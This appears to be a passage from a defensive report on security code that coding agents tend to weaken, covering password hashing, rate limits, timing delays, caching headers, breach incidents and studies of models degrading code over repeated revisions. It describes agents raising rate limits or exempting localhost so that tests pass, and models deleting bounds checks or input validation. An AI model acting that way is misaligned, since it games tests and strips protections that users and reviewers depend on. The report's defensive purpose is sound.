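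The script's result depends on the machine that runs it. In PHP's measurements, a 2011 laptop took 328 milliseconds at cost 12, while a 2019 server processor took 316 milliseconds at cost 13. A coding agent that ran the script on the laptop would choose 12 for a server that could handle 13, which would halve an attacker's work. The error could be larger if the agent runs in a small container that shares its processor with other jobs.

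Lowering bcrypt's work factor is legitimate when these measurements show that the live server can't keep up, the people responsible accept the weaker protection, and the new value still meets current guidance. Going from 12 to 10 cuts the computation needed to crack stolen hashes to a quarter, but 10 is still within OWASP's minimum for bcrypt. Before lowering it, a team can measure whether Argon2id at OWASP's setting would be faster on its own server. A shorter hashing time would not necessarily weaken protection, because Argon2id also makes attackers commit memory to each guess. An agent asked to speed up logins could propose switching to Argon2id, as long as it keeps bcrypt available for accounts that have not yet moved.

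## Delays, dummy work and rate limits

A slow password hash protects accounts after someone has stolen the database. An attacker without the database has to send guesses to the server, which can refuse them, answer them slowly, and avoid revealing which accounts exist. The login handler refuses excess guesses on line 5 and uses the dummy hash on line 13 to hide whether an account exists. Many login systems also pause after a wrong password, and an agent may mistake this delay for an unnecessary sleep call.

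### What a rate limit counts

A rate limit caps how many requests or guesses a server accepts in a given time. The server counts them by account, address or device, and which of these it uses determines which attacks the limit can stop.

| Counted by | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Many guesses at one person's password, from any number of machines | One common password tried on thousands of accounts |
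| Network address | One machine that tries many accounts | An attacker with many addresses |
| Device or session | Repeated guesses from one browser | An attacker who keeps opening new sessions |

Casco's *Why You Need Account-Based Rate Limits* mentions an attack that used 91.3 million addresses for 107.9 million login attempts, so most addresses must have made only one or two. Counting attempts by blocks of neighbouring addresses helps against an attacker who controls a whole block. Tucker's *Seeking advice for implementing a configurable login-delay option* (2026) describes an OpenSSH setting that counts this way, but it would not stop an attack spread over unrelated networks. Many services therefore need one limit per account and another per address. An agent that finds both limiters on the same login page could mistake one for a duplicate.

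The method of counting attempts matters less. With fixed windows, a limit of five attempts a minute resets at the start of each minute, so an attacker can send five guesses at 12:00:59 and five more at 12:01:00. A token bucket prevents this burst. Each account starts with five tokens, each attempt uses one, and the server adds one every 12 seconds until the bucket is full. Both methods allow about five guesses a minute in the long run, so an agent that replaces a token bucket with the simpler fixed window does only modest harm.

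When an account reaches its limit of failed logins, the server can lock it. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a US government requirement, also lets organizations delay the next attempt or notify an administrator. It explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of the risk of denial of service. Anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the server locks out the owner.

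A very low limit makes this easier. ARIN, which assigns internet addresses in North America, locked accounts on its website after five failed attempts. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous complaint to ARIN, proposed a limit closer to 100, the ceiling in NIST's guideline at the time, combined with growing waits or a puzzle that is hard for software. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks* sets a maximum of 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. An agent may therefore have good reason to raise a limit of five on a password form, where there are many possible passwords.

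Other protections may depend on the rate limit. NIST recommends that services reject common passwords, using a list long enough to cover those an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit. If an agent removes the limit, the list becomes too short.

### Guessing a six-digit code

Short numeric codes depend almost entirely on a rate limit. Suppose a service sends a six-digit code that stays valid for ten minutes. There are a million possible codes, and an attacker who never repeats a guess has these chances of finding the right one in time:

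| Limit | Guesses in ten minutes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 guesses for each code | 5 | 0.0005% |
| 10 guesses a second | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 500 guesses a second | 300,000 | 30% |

If the attacker can request another code after a failure, a 30% chance of success rises to 51% (1 - 0.7 × 0.7) with two codes, in twenty minutes. Even a limit of five guesses per code doesn't protect a whole service, because an attacker who makes five guesses on each of 200,000 accounts can expect to get into one. The service also needs a limit on attempts across all accounts.

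In 2024 the security company Oasis Security found that Microsoft's login wrongly applied its limit on guesses to each session. After the password, the login page asked for a six-digit code from an app on the user's phone. Hason (2025), in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*, reports that the server allowed ten failed codes per session. Oasis's researchers opened new sessions, many at a time, and continued guessing.

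The app shows a new code every 30 seconds, but Microsoft accepted each one for about three minutes to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks. In that time the researchers could try about 3% of all codes. This means roughly 30,000 guesses, or 3,000 sessions with ten guesses each. An attacker who repeated this 24 times, which took about 70 minutes, had a better than even chance of getting in:

```
chance of failing once       1 - 0.03   = 0.97
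chance of failing 24 times   0.97^24    = 0.48
chance of getting in         1 - 0.48   = 0.52
```

If the server had allowed ten failures per account in each three-minute period, the same 24 rounds would have given the attacker 240 guesses and a 0.024% chance of success. An agent could introduce Microsoft's mistake as an optimization, because a session's data is often already in memory, whereas a counter for the account may need a database lookup. A test that enters 11 wrong codes in one session would still pass, because the server would refuse the last one.

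The attacker needed the password first, but codes exist to protect accounts whose passwords have leaked. The account's owner received no warning about the failed attempts. Microsoft deployed a temporary fix on 4 July 2024 and a permanent one on 9 October. The new limit is much stricter and, once triggered, lasts about half a day.

### WhatsApp's contact lookup

Rate limits also stop people from copying a whole database through lookups that are each harmless on their own. WhatsApp checks the phone numbers in a user's address book and reports which ones have accounts. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in Vienna used this feature to find 3.5 billion accounts between December 2024 and April 2025. They generated 63 billion plausible numbers for 245 countries and checked them from one university server with five WhatsApp accounts.

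Each session could check 7,000 numbers a second, so five sessions would need about three weeks to check all 63 billion. An earlier study, which used the official app, took 34 days to check 50.5 million numbers. The Vienna group queried WhatsApp's servers directly and could have checked that many in about half an hour. They made no attempt to hide, and WhatsApp blocked them only once, temporarily, after an error of their own.

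The results included users' public profile pictures and "about" texts. They also included accounts in China and Myanmar, where the authorities ban WhatsApp and users risk punishment. The researchers deleted the data before publishing.

A limit on requests would hardly have slowed the researchers who looked up WhatsApp accounts in bulk, because they put 50,000 phone numbers into each request. At 7,000 numbers a second, a session sends one request about every seven seconds, which looks like light use. A strict limit on numbers would interfere with ordinary users, whose apps look up the same contacts repeatedly. WhatsApp's fix limits the estimated number of different accounts each user has looked up since creating their own. The estimate uses a probabilistic data structure, which needs much less memory than a full list. An agent asked to simplify this code might replace the structure with an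 ordinary request counter, and the limit would then miss lookups sent in large batches.

Gegenhuber and colleagues first told Meta, WhatsApp's owner, about weak rate limits in September 2024. Meta treated a second report as a duplicate and at first closed a third as "not applicable". Meta and the researchers began cooperating closely only at the end of August 2025, shortly before the planned publication, and the researchers confirmed by early October that the fix worked. In its statement, WhatsApp said the lookups exceeded "our intended limits" but did not say whether an effective limit had ever been in place.

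### Removing a limit and never adding one

Unlike most protections in the login handler, which can be removed without affecting a test, a rate limit can make tests fail while it is working correctly. Suppose a server allows five login attempts a minute from one address, and its test suite logs in 40 times from the same machine. The sixth login gets the reply "Too many attempts", and many later tests fail. An agent told to get the tests passing has a strong reason to weaken the limit.

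To get tests to pass, a coding agent might raise the rate limit to 10,000 in settings that the live server also uses, or exempt 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. An exemption intended only for tests can also remove the limit for every visitor if the live server receives its traffic through a proxy program on the same machine, because all visitors may then appear to come from 127.0.0.1. Clearing the counters before each test is better because it leaves the limit unchanged.

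An agent can also weaken a rate limit by making the check faster. Large services run several copies of a program and often keep the counters in a shared database, so each request has to wait for a reply over the network. Moving the counters into each copy's own memory avoids the wait, but each copy then counts attempts separately. If the limit is five attempts a minute and there are eight copies, an attacker whose requests reach all of them gets 40. A test that runs a single copy cannot detect the difference.

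A coding agent that builds a new service may never add a rate limit. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave two coding agents six tasks that included a login system, file uploads and production settings. The prompts described features and didn't mention security. Across 12 sessions, six for each agent, neither agent added a rate limit to any part of any application. Twenty rapid failed logins triggered no delay, lockout or refusal. Four automated scanners reported no problems in the code because none of them checks for missing rate limits.

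Ong and Vikati ask readers to interpret this result narrowly. They had not requested a limit, and many companies apply one at a gateway in front of the application. The 12 sessions also cover only two web frameworks, and the three repeat runs on one of them gave identical results. Still, an agent working only on the application cannot assume that a gateway exists, so it should at least mention that the login page has no limit.

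Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes an experiment by the security company DryRun, in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each built a family allergy tracker and a racing game from product descriptions without security guidance. Every codebase defined rate-limiting middleware, a component that can inspect each request before the rest of the program handles it, but no agent connected it to the application. DryRun's scanner found 143 security issues in 30 pull requests (proposed sets of changes).

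DryRun sells the scanner it used, which is a reason for caution about the total of 143. Its finding about unconnected middleware is much easier to verify, and resembles the unconnected device check in the migration by Alves and colleagues.

Neither experiment measured how often agents remove a working limit, because neither gave them an application that had one. But a later cleanup agent would correctly identify unconnected middleware as unused and might delete it. Deleting it would not immediately make the service less safe, but it would remove the only sign that somebody had intended to limit requests. The agent should report the missing connection before deleting anything.

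A reviewer can see a deleted rate limit in the diff, but to notice that a login page never had one, they have to know that it needs one.

### Hashing a password for a user who does not exist

The dummy hash on line 13 uses a technique Django adopted in 2013. Until then, Django hashed the submitted password only if the username existed. Paglierani's *Account enumeration through timing attack in password verification in django.contrib.auth* reported the resulting timing difference.

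Another contributor, Sasha Romijn, measured the leak by creating a single user called `abbaf` and trying all 7,776 five-letter names that use only the letters a to f. Five attempts per name were enough to identify the real one, because the server took two to ten times as long to reject it. The test ran on one computer without network delays, but Romijn expected a difference that large to show over a modern network too. An attacker who knows which names are real can concentrate password guesses on them. On a dating or medical site, having an account may itself be private.

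Paglierani's first patch hashed a dummy password on every login and then checked the real or dummy user. This closed the gap but made real users wait for two hashes, which could add a few hundred milliseconds. Django's developers chose to hash once in either case. In simplified form, the code now does this:

```
1  user = find_user(username)
2  if user does not exist:
3      User().set_password(password)
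4  else if user.check_password(password) and user.is_active:
5      return user
```

Line 3 creates a user, hashes the password for it and discards both. With the final patch, Romijn made 30 attempts per name, and the real name's response time fell near the middle of the range. Small timing differences remained in the database lookup, but this test could not detect them. Some of Django's developers had doubted that an incomplete fix was worth the added complexity. Romijn's measurements are good evidence that it was, since the hash accounted for nearly all of the leak.

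Paglierani had also proposed a random wait of between a quarter and half a second. Paul McMillan, another developer, rejected it because an attacker can always take more samples. Such a wait would have a standard deviation of about 72 milliseconds. Averaging over 100 attempts on the same name reduces the uncertainty to about 7 milliseconds, so a hash that takes 200 milliseconds is easy to detect.

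In the real code, a comment above line 3 explains the call's purpose and gives the ticket number, so an agent has less excuse for deleting it than in the login handler. The risk in line 4 is less obvious. Programmers often put a fast condition before a slow one so that the program can skip the slow one. If an agent moves the `is_active` check first, Django will reject a deactivated account without hashing anything. Django's developers declined to reverse the two conditions for this reason (*Security concerrn in ModelBackend*).

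Another proposal was to replace `set_password` on line 3 with `make_password`, which produces a hash without a user. Claude Paroz objected in Django's *Replace call to User.set_password with make_password in authenticate* (2024) that some projects add their own slow work to `set_password`. For those projects, the replacement could make the response for a missing user faster again.

Django has had to close the same kind of leak several times since 2013:

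- Corgea's *Django User Enumeration Vulnerability* records a flaw in the password hasher of versions before 1.8.10 and 1.9.3.
- In 2024, Django fixed a leak that affected users with unusable passwords, such as people who can log in only through another service. The fix hashes a random string and ignores the result.
- In early 2026, Django fixed a leak in its code for logins through the Apache web server, and rated it low in severity.

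The last of these leaks occurred because the Apache code did not run the hasher for inactive users. Walls explains in *Centralize mitigations against timing attacks targeting user enumeration* that Django's security team suspected repeated code was the cause. Several parts of Django had their own copy of the protection, and no shared function combined the steps. Developers have since moved the protection into one place. Removing repeated security code can therefore be an improvement, as long as every caller still gets the protection.

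A dummy hash is of little use if another page reveals which accounts exist. Before version 1.6, Django's password reset form showed visitors whether an account existed, so an attacker did not need to time logins to find out. A site that publishes its usernames, such as a forum, may also have little reason to keep the extra hash. An agent cannot tell from the login code alone whether the hash is unnecessary, so it would have to check the registration and reset pages first.

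### Minimum times and failure delays

OpenSSH hides differences in timing with a wait. In a 2018 change, dtucker (2018), in *Defend against user enumeration timing attacks*, set a minimum time for each failed login. The minimum is 5 milliseconds plus up to about 4 more, which the server calculates from the username and a secret. The code works roughly like this:

```
1  target = 0.005 + extra_time(secret, username)
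2  elapsed = now() - start
3  while target < elapsed:
4      target = target * 2
5  sleep(target - elapsed)
```

For a username whose target is 7 milliseconds, the server replies at these times:

| Login fails after | Target after doubling | Sleep | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 7 ms | 5 ms | 7 ms |
| 6 ms | 7 ms | 1 ms | 7 ms |
| 10 ms | 14 ms | 4 ms | 14 ms |
| 100 ms | 112 ms | 12 ms | 112 ms |

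An attacker can't distinguish a failure after 2 milliseconds from one after 6. The extra time is fixed for each username, so an attacker can't average it away by taking more samples, as they could with the random wait that Django rejected. It also makes response times differ between two usernames even if neither exists. A small timing difference can still become larger if one failure comes just before the target time and another just after it.

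This code looks odd to an agent because it doubles a number for no stated reason and then sleeps, and the login fails either way. The doubling was in fact wasteful. Belyavskiy (2023), in *Defend against user enumeration timing attacks*, pointed out that it could greatly prolong a login that was already slow. For example, with a target of 7 milliseconds, a login that failed after 3.6 seconds would not get a reply until about 7.2 seconds.

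Belyavskiy proposed capping the delay and skipping it for the "none" login method, which reveals nothing about a user. OpenSSH adopted both changes in version 9.5 and set the cap at 5 seconds. Belyavskiy started from what the delay was meant to hide and removed only the parts that did not help hide it, and an agent could do the same.

A missing delay can count as a vulnerability. In July 2026, OpenSSH (2026) fixed several cases where the server did not enforce its minimum delay. A copy of the fix on GitCode adds the delay to failed logins through GSSAPI, an interface that company networks often use for single sign-on. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-60001* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. An agent that deleted one of these delays to speed up failed logins would reintroduce the flaw.

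Other delays are long enough for people to notice. PAM, the framework that many Linux programs use to check passwords, lets a program or one of its login modules request a wait after a failure. Linux-PAM's *pam_fail_delay(3)* states that PAM takes the longest request and varies it randomly by up to 50%, so a 3-second request produces a wait of 1.5 to 4.5 seconds. According to the manual, the wait is meant to slow down password guessing and hide how long the check itself took.

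### When to remove a sleep

Critics are right that a sleep meant to slow guessing barely slows an attacker who sends requests in parallel, and that it ties up the server. With a 3-second wait after each failure, an attacker can make 28,800 guesses a day over one connection and 28.8 million over a thousand. Tucker makes the same point about PAM's delay, which applies only within one login session, and recommends also limiting simultaneous connections.

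The effect of a login delay on a server depends on the server's design. Many web servers assign a thread, a separate line of execution, to each request. If a server has 200 threads and each wrong password keeps one asleep for 3 seconds, about 67 wrong passwords a second will occupy them all. Honest users then cannot log in or load a page. Squiz's *auth.user.delay-length-seconds*, the documentation for one product's login delay, warns of this. If a server handles all its connections on a single thread, an ordinary sleep halts them all. Linux-PAM advises such programs to mark the connection as blocked until a timer runs out and to serve other users meanwhile.

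The objection applies much less to OpenSSH's minimum time. That delay usually lasts only a few milliseconds, and it hides information instead of slowing guesses. Opening a thousand connections gives an attacker more measurements, but each one still includes the delay. An agent therefore has to find out what a sleep is for before applying the usual argument against blocking calls.

A long sleep that holds a thread after each wrong password is worth removing, but only once a better limit is in place. The server can store, for each account, the earliest time it will accept another attempt. If that time is 3 seconds after the last failure, a thousand connections together get one guess at that account every 3 seconds, and no thread has to wait. The server must check and update the stored time in a single step, or many simultaneous requests could pass the check before the first one records a failure.

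An attacker could abuse the stored time to keep the real owner out, as with a lockout. A service can reduce this risk by keeping a separate counter for devices that have logged in before. Tucker warns that measures against password guessing can make denial of service easier, and suggests turning off password logins where users can manage without them. Once password logins are off, a delay that only slows password guessing has no purpose, and an agent can delete it. OpenSSH's minimum time should stay, because other login methods can also reveal which usernames exist.

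## Pages and data that must not be cached

Line 19 of the login handler adds the header `Cache-Control: no-store` to the reply. This header forbids caches from storing the account page. A cache keeps earlier results so that a program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again. Caching speeds up most websites, so an agent asked to improve response times will look for places to add it and for headers that prevent it.

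A copy of a response can stay in several places:

- the browser's HTTP cache, usually on the user's disk;
- the browser's back/forward cache, which holds whole pages in memory so that the Back button works instantly;
- a shared cache, such as a content delivery network (CDN), whose servers stand between visitors and the website and answer many requests from stored copies;
- the application's own memory, where programmers often keep the results of slow lookups.

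### What the directives mean

*RFC 9111*, the internet standard for HTTP caches edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, makes reusing stored responses the default. A website has to send a directive to prevent this.

| Cache-Control | Browser's HTTP cache | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| `no-store` | Must not store the response | Must not store the response |
| `no-cache` | May store it, but must check with the server before each reuse | The same |
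| `private` | May store and reuse it | Must not store it |
| No header | May store it and estimate how long it stays valid | The same, with an exception for some signed-in requests |

Despite its name, `no-cache` allows the browser to store a page, but the browser must check with the server before reusing it. The check saves time when the page has not changed, because the server can confirm the stored copy without sending the page again. An agent that replaces `no-store`, which forbids storage, with `no-cache` lets the browser leave a copy of an account page on the disk.

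The browser may skip the check when the user presses Back, because the standard lets browsers redisplay old pages from their history. Ruter (2025), in *Instant Back/Forward Navigations in WordPress*, saw browsers do this with signed-in pages marked `no-cache`, even after the user had logged out.

WordPress sends signed-in users both the `private` and `no-store` cache directives. Under the HTTP standard, `private` adds nothing to `no-store`, but WordPress's developers included it because some shared caches may ignore `no-store` and obey `private`. An agent could easily delete `private` as a duplicate.

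The exception in the table concerns requests with an `Authorization` header, which programs often use to prove who they are. A shared cache must not reuse the response to such a request unless the response includes the `public`, `s-maxage` or `must-revalidate` directive. An agent might add `must-revalidate` to make caching stricter, and thereby let a shared cache send one user's response to another until that response expires. The rule doesn't protect websites that recognize users by cookies, and Fielding and colleagues warn that caches often reuse responses that set a cookie.

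### Alice's page and Bob's request

In this constructed example, a shop's server builds the page at `/account` for the user identified by the login cookie. An agent told to speed up the site changes the page's `Cache-Control` header from `private, no-store` to `public, max-age=600`, which allows any cache to reuse the page for ten minutes.

1. Alice requests `/account`. The CDN has no copy, so it forwards the request to the server, which reads Alice's cookie and builds a page with Alice's address and orders.
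2. The CDN sends the page to Alice and stores a copy under the address `/account`.
3. Two minutes later Bob requests `/account` with a different cookie. The CDN finds the stored copy and sends it to Bob.

The server never receives Bob's request, so it cannot check who Bob is. The problem is the cache key, the information a cache uses to find a stored response. The key must include at least the request method and the address, but many caches store only responses to GET, the usual method for loading a page, so they use the address alone.

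A test that logs in as Alice and loads her account page twice will pass, and the second load will be faster. If the server takes 300 milliseconds to build the page, the CDN takes 20 to send a copy, and 100 people open their account pages within ten minutes, the average time falls from 300 milliseconds to about 23, but 99 of them see the first person's account. A test that loads the page as two different users would catch the mistake.

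The header `Vary: Cookie` would prevent the leak, because the cache could then reuse the page only for requests with the same cookie. But each visitor would need a separate copy, so the CDN would save little work.

### Steam and Railway

On 25 December 2015, a denial-of-service attack hit the online shop of the games platform Steam. Valve (2015), which runs Steam, reported that traffic rose 2,000% above the average for its sale. A partner company managing Steam's web caches deployed new rules to reduce load on the servers while still letting real customers in. A second set of rules, deployed during a second wave of the attack, wrongly cached pages for signed-in users.

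For 90 minutes, customers of Valve's shop received pages that the server had built for other people. Some saw the front page in the wrong language, and others saw a stranger's account. Pages requested by about 34,000 users may have reached somebody else. These pages could include billing addresses, purchase histories, email addresses and the last two digits of a credit card number, but not passwords or full card numbers. Valve closed the shop until it had reviewed all the caching rules and its partner's servers had deleted their cached pages.

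A similar fault occurred on 30 March 2026 at Railway, which hosts other people's applications and lets customers choose whether to use its CDN. According to Cooper's *Incident Report* (2026), an engineer deployed a change that would let the company manage cached files separately for each domain. In Railway's *CDN caching incident on 30 March, 2026* (2026), an employee explained that the change had overridden the check that skips caching for domains without the CDN. For 52 minutes, Railway cached pages on about 0.05% of its domains, all of which had caching turned off, and some users received pages meant for others.

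The CDN still obeyed any `Cache-Control` header that an application sent, but it stored most GET responses that lacked one. An application that sent `no-store` was therefore protected. The day before, when its domain had no CDN, the header had seemed to do nothing for shared caching, and an agent could have made a good case for deleting it.

The standard's ban on reusing responses to requests with an `Authorization` header should also have helped, but Railway told Popovic in *Request for Compensation Regarding CDN Incident and Data Exposure Risk* that its CDN supplier had admitted not following it. Popovic's users were seeing one another's data, and Popovic had spent several hours looking for the fault in the application's code. *Railway caching all HTTP responses including authenticated API*, a report by another customer, describes server logs with almost no GET requests. That customer added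 `no-store` during the incident, but it didn't help, probably because the CDN was answering from stored copies and never fetched the new header.

### Chrome's back/forward cache

Browsers have usually kept `no-store` pages out of the back/forward cache as well. Safari once cached them, but stopped after people complained that the Back button still showed pages after logout.

Keeping these pages out of the back/forward cache makes the web noticeably slower. Ruter cites Chrome data showing that one in ten navigations on desktop and one in five on mobile go back or forward. According to Chrome for Developers' *Enabling bfcache for Cache-Control* (2024), `no-store` prevented the browser from using the cache for about 7% of back/forward navigations on desktop and 17% on mobile. Many of the pages held nothing sensitive, and their developers had used `no-store` only to make sure visitors saw fresh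 content.

Chrome's developers therefore decided to admit some `no-store` pages, and expected the change to reach all users in March and April 2025. They set several conditions:

- Chrome discards the page if cookies or other login data change, as they normally do at logout.
- It keeps the page for at most 3 minutes, instead of the usual 10.
- It discards the page if a script on it has fetched further data marked `no-store`.
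- It excludes pages that use certain features, such as WebSocket connections, through which private data could arrive unmarked.
- Companies can turn the change off, for example on shared computers.

These conditions gave up most of the possible gain in speed. In the public discussion of *Intent to Ship* (Daly, 2023), the team reported that `no-store` alone blocked 18.76% of back and forward navigations in a trial in Chrome's beta version. The conditions would recover 6.70%. Ignoring changes to cookies that scripts can read would have recovered another 1.38%, but the team chose the stricter rule.

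Yoav Weiss, one of the reviewers, worried about websites that end a session on the server but leave the browser's cookie unchanged. On a shared computer, the next person could then press Back and see the previous user's page, which the server would have refused to send. Daly had argued earlier that people can already keep reading a page they have left open after a site withdraws access, if the site doesn't update open pages. That argument doesn't cover users who have left the page and logged out, who have reason to think it is gone. Chrome's security reviewers recognized the same risk but accepted it because it lasts only three minutes.

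Others objected that the change broke an implicit promise to developers. The software company SAP called the exceptions counter-intuitive and asked for official documentation, if possible in an internet standard. Daly argued that RFC 9111 covers only HTTP caches and the back/forward cache is not one. The RFC mostly supports Daly, since it lets browsers decide whether to apply `no-store` to their history, but it also strongly encourages them not to surprise developers who expect the directives to apply. The reviewers approved the change on condition that Chrome published advice for developers on handling logout.

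Vladimir Levin also pointed out in the discussion that Chrome might briefly show an image of the old page before the page's own script could check whether the user was still logged in. The team fixed this flaw before starting its experiment with `no-store` pages in Chrome's developer version.

The next person to use a library computer may see a logged-out user's pages just by pressing Back. Some security engineers consider this problem minor. In *Content in cache after logout*, Google tells people who report such pages that it will not treat them as bugs, because an attacker with access to the computer could install a program that records passwords. This is true of a determined attacker, but it doesn't address the risk from someone who would only press Back.

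An agent working on speed is likely to find the performance advice without this discussion. Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, fails a page on its back/forward cache test if the browser can't restore it, whatever the reason, according to Chrome for Developers. *Back/forward cache (BFCache)*, a specification.website guide updated in May 2026, says "Do not set `Cache-Control: no-store` on HTML", with no exception for account pages. Chrome for Developers' *Test back/forward cache*, however, recommends the header for pages with personal information. An agent that followed the specification.website guide literally would delete line 19.

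### Caching permission checks

Applications also cache data that no browser ever receives, including decisions about who may do what. A program may look up a user's permissions in the database on every request and get the same answer thousands of times, so a profiler will make the lookup seem redundant. An agent might add a ten-minute cache like this:

```
1  function may_open(user, document):
2      key = "open:" + document.id
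3      if cache has key, stored less than 600 seconds ago:
4          return cache[key]
5      cache[key] = look_up_permission(user, document)
6      return cache[key]
```

The cache key on line 2 includes the document but not the user. If Alice is allowed to open the document, Bob is not, and Alice asks first, the cache stores "yes" and Bob can open it too for the next ten minutes. If Bob asks first, Alice is locked out. The team is more likely to hear about the lockout, which exposes no data, because Alice will probably complain and Bob may never mention his extra access.

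Adding the user's identity to the key fixes this, but a revoked permission still works until its cache entry expires. If the program caches an employee's permission for ten minutes at 9:00 and a manager dismisses the employee at 9:01, the cache keeps returning "yes" until 9:10. Some caches restart the expiry timer each time a program reads an entry, so a script that requests the document every minute could keep its access indefinitely.

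A cache key can also contain too little of the user's identity. LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs call AI models, had an option to accept JWTs, signed tokens that state who the caller is. To avoid repeating a lookup, it cached each user's details under the first 20 characters of the token. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Security Update* that tokens signed with the same algorithm begin with the same characters. In a common type of JWT, the first 20 encode only `{"alg":"RS256",`, which names the algorithm. An attacker could therefore forge a token that matched another user's cache entry and take over that user's session.

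LiteLLM rated the flaw critical, although it affected only installations that had turned the option on. The fix kept the cache but used a hash of the whole token as the key. In one of the studies in the next section, an AI model also added caching to token validation.

### When caching is safe

The safest way to speed up a signed-in page is often to cache only the parts that are the same for everyone. A shop can let the CDN store product descriptions and pictures, and have the server supply the customer's name, address and orders on each visit.

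A browser can keep a personal page if the site marks it `private` and makes sure it disappears at logout. Ruter built a WordPress plugin that does this. When someone logs in, the plugin puts a random session code in a cookie and in every page. A script compares the two when the browser restores a page, and if they differ, it wipes the page and reloads it. The plugin leaves `no-store` in place for users without JavaScript, whose browsers can't run the check.

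An earlier design seemed to work only because Ruter was testing with the browser's developer tools open and the HTTP cache disabled. With the tools closed, pages reappeared after logout. An agent that tests a similar change in an automated browser should therefore leave both caches on.

Permission checks are easiest to cache within a single request. If a page lists 50 documents and the program checks for each one whether Alice is an administrator, it can instead look this up once and discard the answer after sending the page. That removes 49 of the 50 lookups, and a dismissed employee still loses access at the next request.

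A longer-lived permission cache needs the user, the action and the object in its key. The program should also delete the affected entries as soon as somebody's rights change. If several copies of the program keep separate caches, the deletion has to reach all of them, so a short lifetime is still useful in case one misses it. Whoever is responsible for access should decide the maximum lifetime. A permission that is a minute out of date may be acceptable for reading a staff newsletter, but a program should look up the current permission before it makes a payment or changes a password.

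## What studies of coding agents have measured

Researchers have not counted how often coding agents delete code that wipes secrets from memory or lower the work factor of password hashes. In the closest experiments, researchers start with secure code, ask an AI model to improve it many times in a row, and check for missing protections. Other studies cover parts of the problem, such as how often a "simplified" program gives different results, or whether agents are too cautious to delete much code.

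### Ten rounds of improvement

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, collected ten samples of C and Java code for tasks such as allocating memory, validating login tokens and hashing passwords. Expert reviewers and static analyzers (tools that search source code for known faulty patterns without running it) had found no vulnerabilities in the samples. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revise each sample ten times in a row, each time working from its previous revision. They did this for each of four kinds of request and searched all 400 revised samples for flaws.

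| Request | Flaws | Critical flaws | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 | 30% |
| Add a feature | 158 | 29 | 18% |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 | 18% |
| "Improve" it, with no detail | 67 | 14 | 21% |

The efficiency requests typically told the model to keep the same functionality, but they still led to the most critical flaws. In one example, the model removed the bounds checks from a memory allocation function in the first round. These checks keep a program from reading or writing outside its buffers, and removing them saves a little time.

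Vague requests could cause similar damage. When asked only to improve some database code, GPT-4o simplified it in the second round and stopped using parameterized queries. These queries keep a user's text separate from the database command so that an attacker can't insert commands. In another sample, GPT-4o responded to a request for new features by adding a cache to the token check, which created a timing leak.

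In the first two examples, the model deleted a working protection. The totals don't show how often it did that, because they also include faults in code the model added. By the tenth round, for instance, the memory allocation function contained complicated pointer arithmetic that risked overflowing a buffer. Shukla and colleagues report totals by request and by type of flaw but not by sample, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o weakened the password hashing. They also deliberately ran the experiment without a developer reading each revision, as one normally would. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

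*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with newer models. The researchers prepared 24 single-file programs in Python and Java, each 25 to 392 lines long with its own tests. GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each revised every program ten times under each of four kinds of request. This produced 288 series of ten revisions (24 programs × 4 kinds of request × 3 models), which the researchers call chains.

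Semgrep, a static analyzer, found more high-severity or critical flaws in the code at the end than at the start in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. That is about 20 of the 288 chains in total.

The published rates for each type of request come from a separate run of 96 chains with GPT-4o, and they count flaws of any severity:

| Request | Chains with more flaws after ten rounds |
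|---|---|
| Add features | 52.8% |
| Vague request to improve | 44.5% |
| Improve performance | 38.2% |
| Improve security | 28.6% |

These figures are best read as a rough ranking. Each request had 24 chains, so 38.2% would mean 9.2 chains, which is impossible. The four rates also average 41.0%, but the paper's overall rate for the run is 43.7%.

### Losses that a scanner does not report

A static analyzer reports only the patterns it has rules for. Latent security degradation is the loss or weakening of protective code that triggers none of those rules. In the clearest case Chen and colleagues describe, a user asked a model to "simplify the code", and it deleted `validate_user_input`, a function that checked text before the program used it in a database query. The query was still parameterized, so the analyzers Semgrep and CodeQL reported no problem. But the program had lost a second layer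 of defence, which would matter if someone later rewrote the query carelessly.

In another case, the model, asked to "optimize performance", replaced specific error handling with an empty block that discarded every error. Both edits resemble removing the dummy hash or the wipe from the login handler, because the remaining code contains nothing a scanner would flag.

To measure such losses, Chen and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, look for security weaknesses in each program before the first revision and after the last. A chain counted as degraded if Claude found more the second time. They then compared several gates, which are checks a revision must pass before the next round can build on it. They ran this comparison only on GPT-5-Nano.

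| Gate | More serious flaws, according to Semgrep | Latent degradation | Chains degraded, if there were 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 12 |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 22 |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% | 20 |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% | 12 |
| Tests, Semgrep, a limit on the size of changes, and code anchors | 0% | 2.1% | 2 |

Putting security advice in the prompt, or having the model criticize its own work, gave 10.4% in each case.

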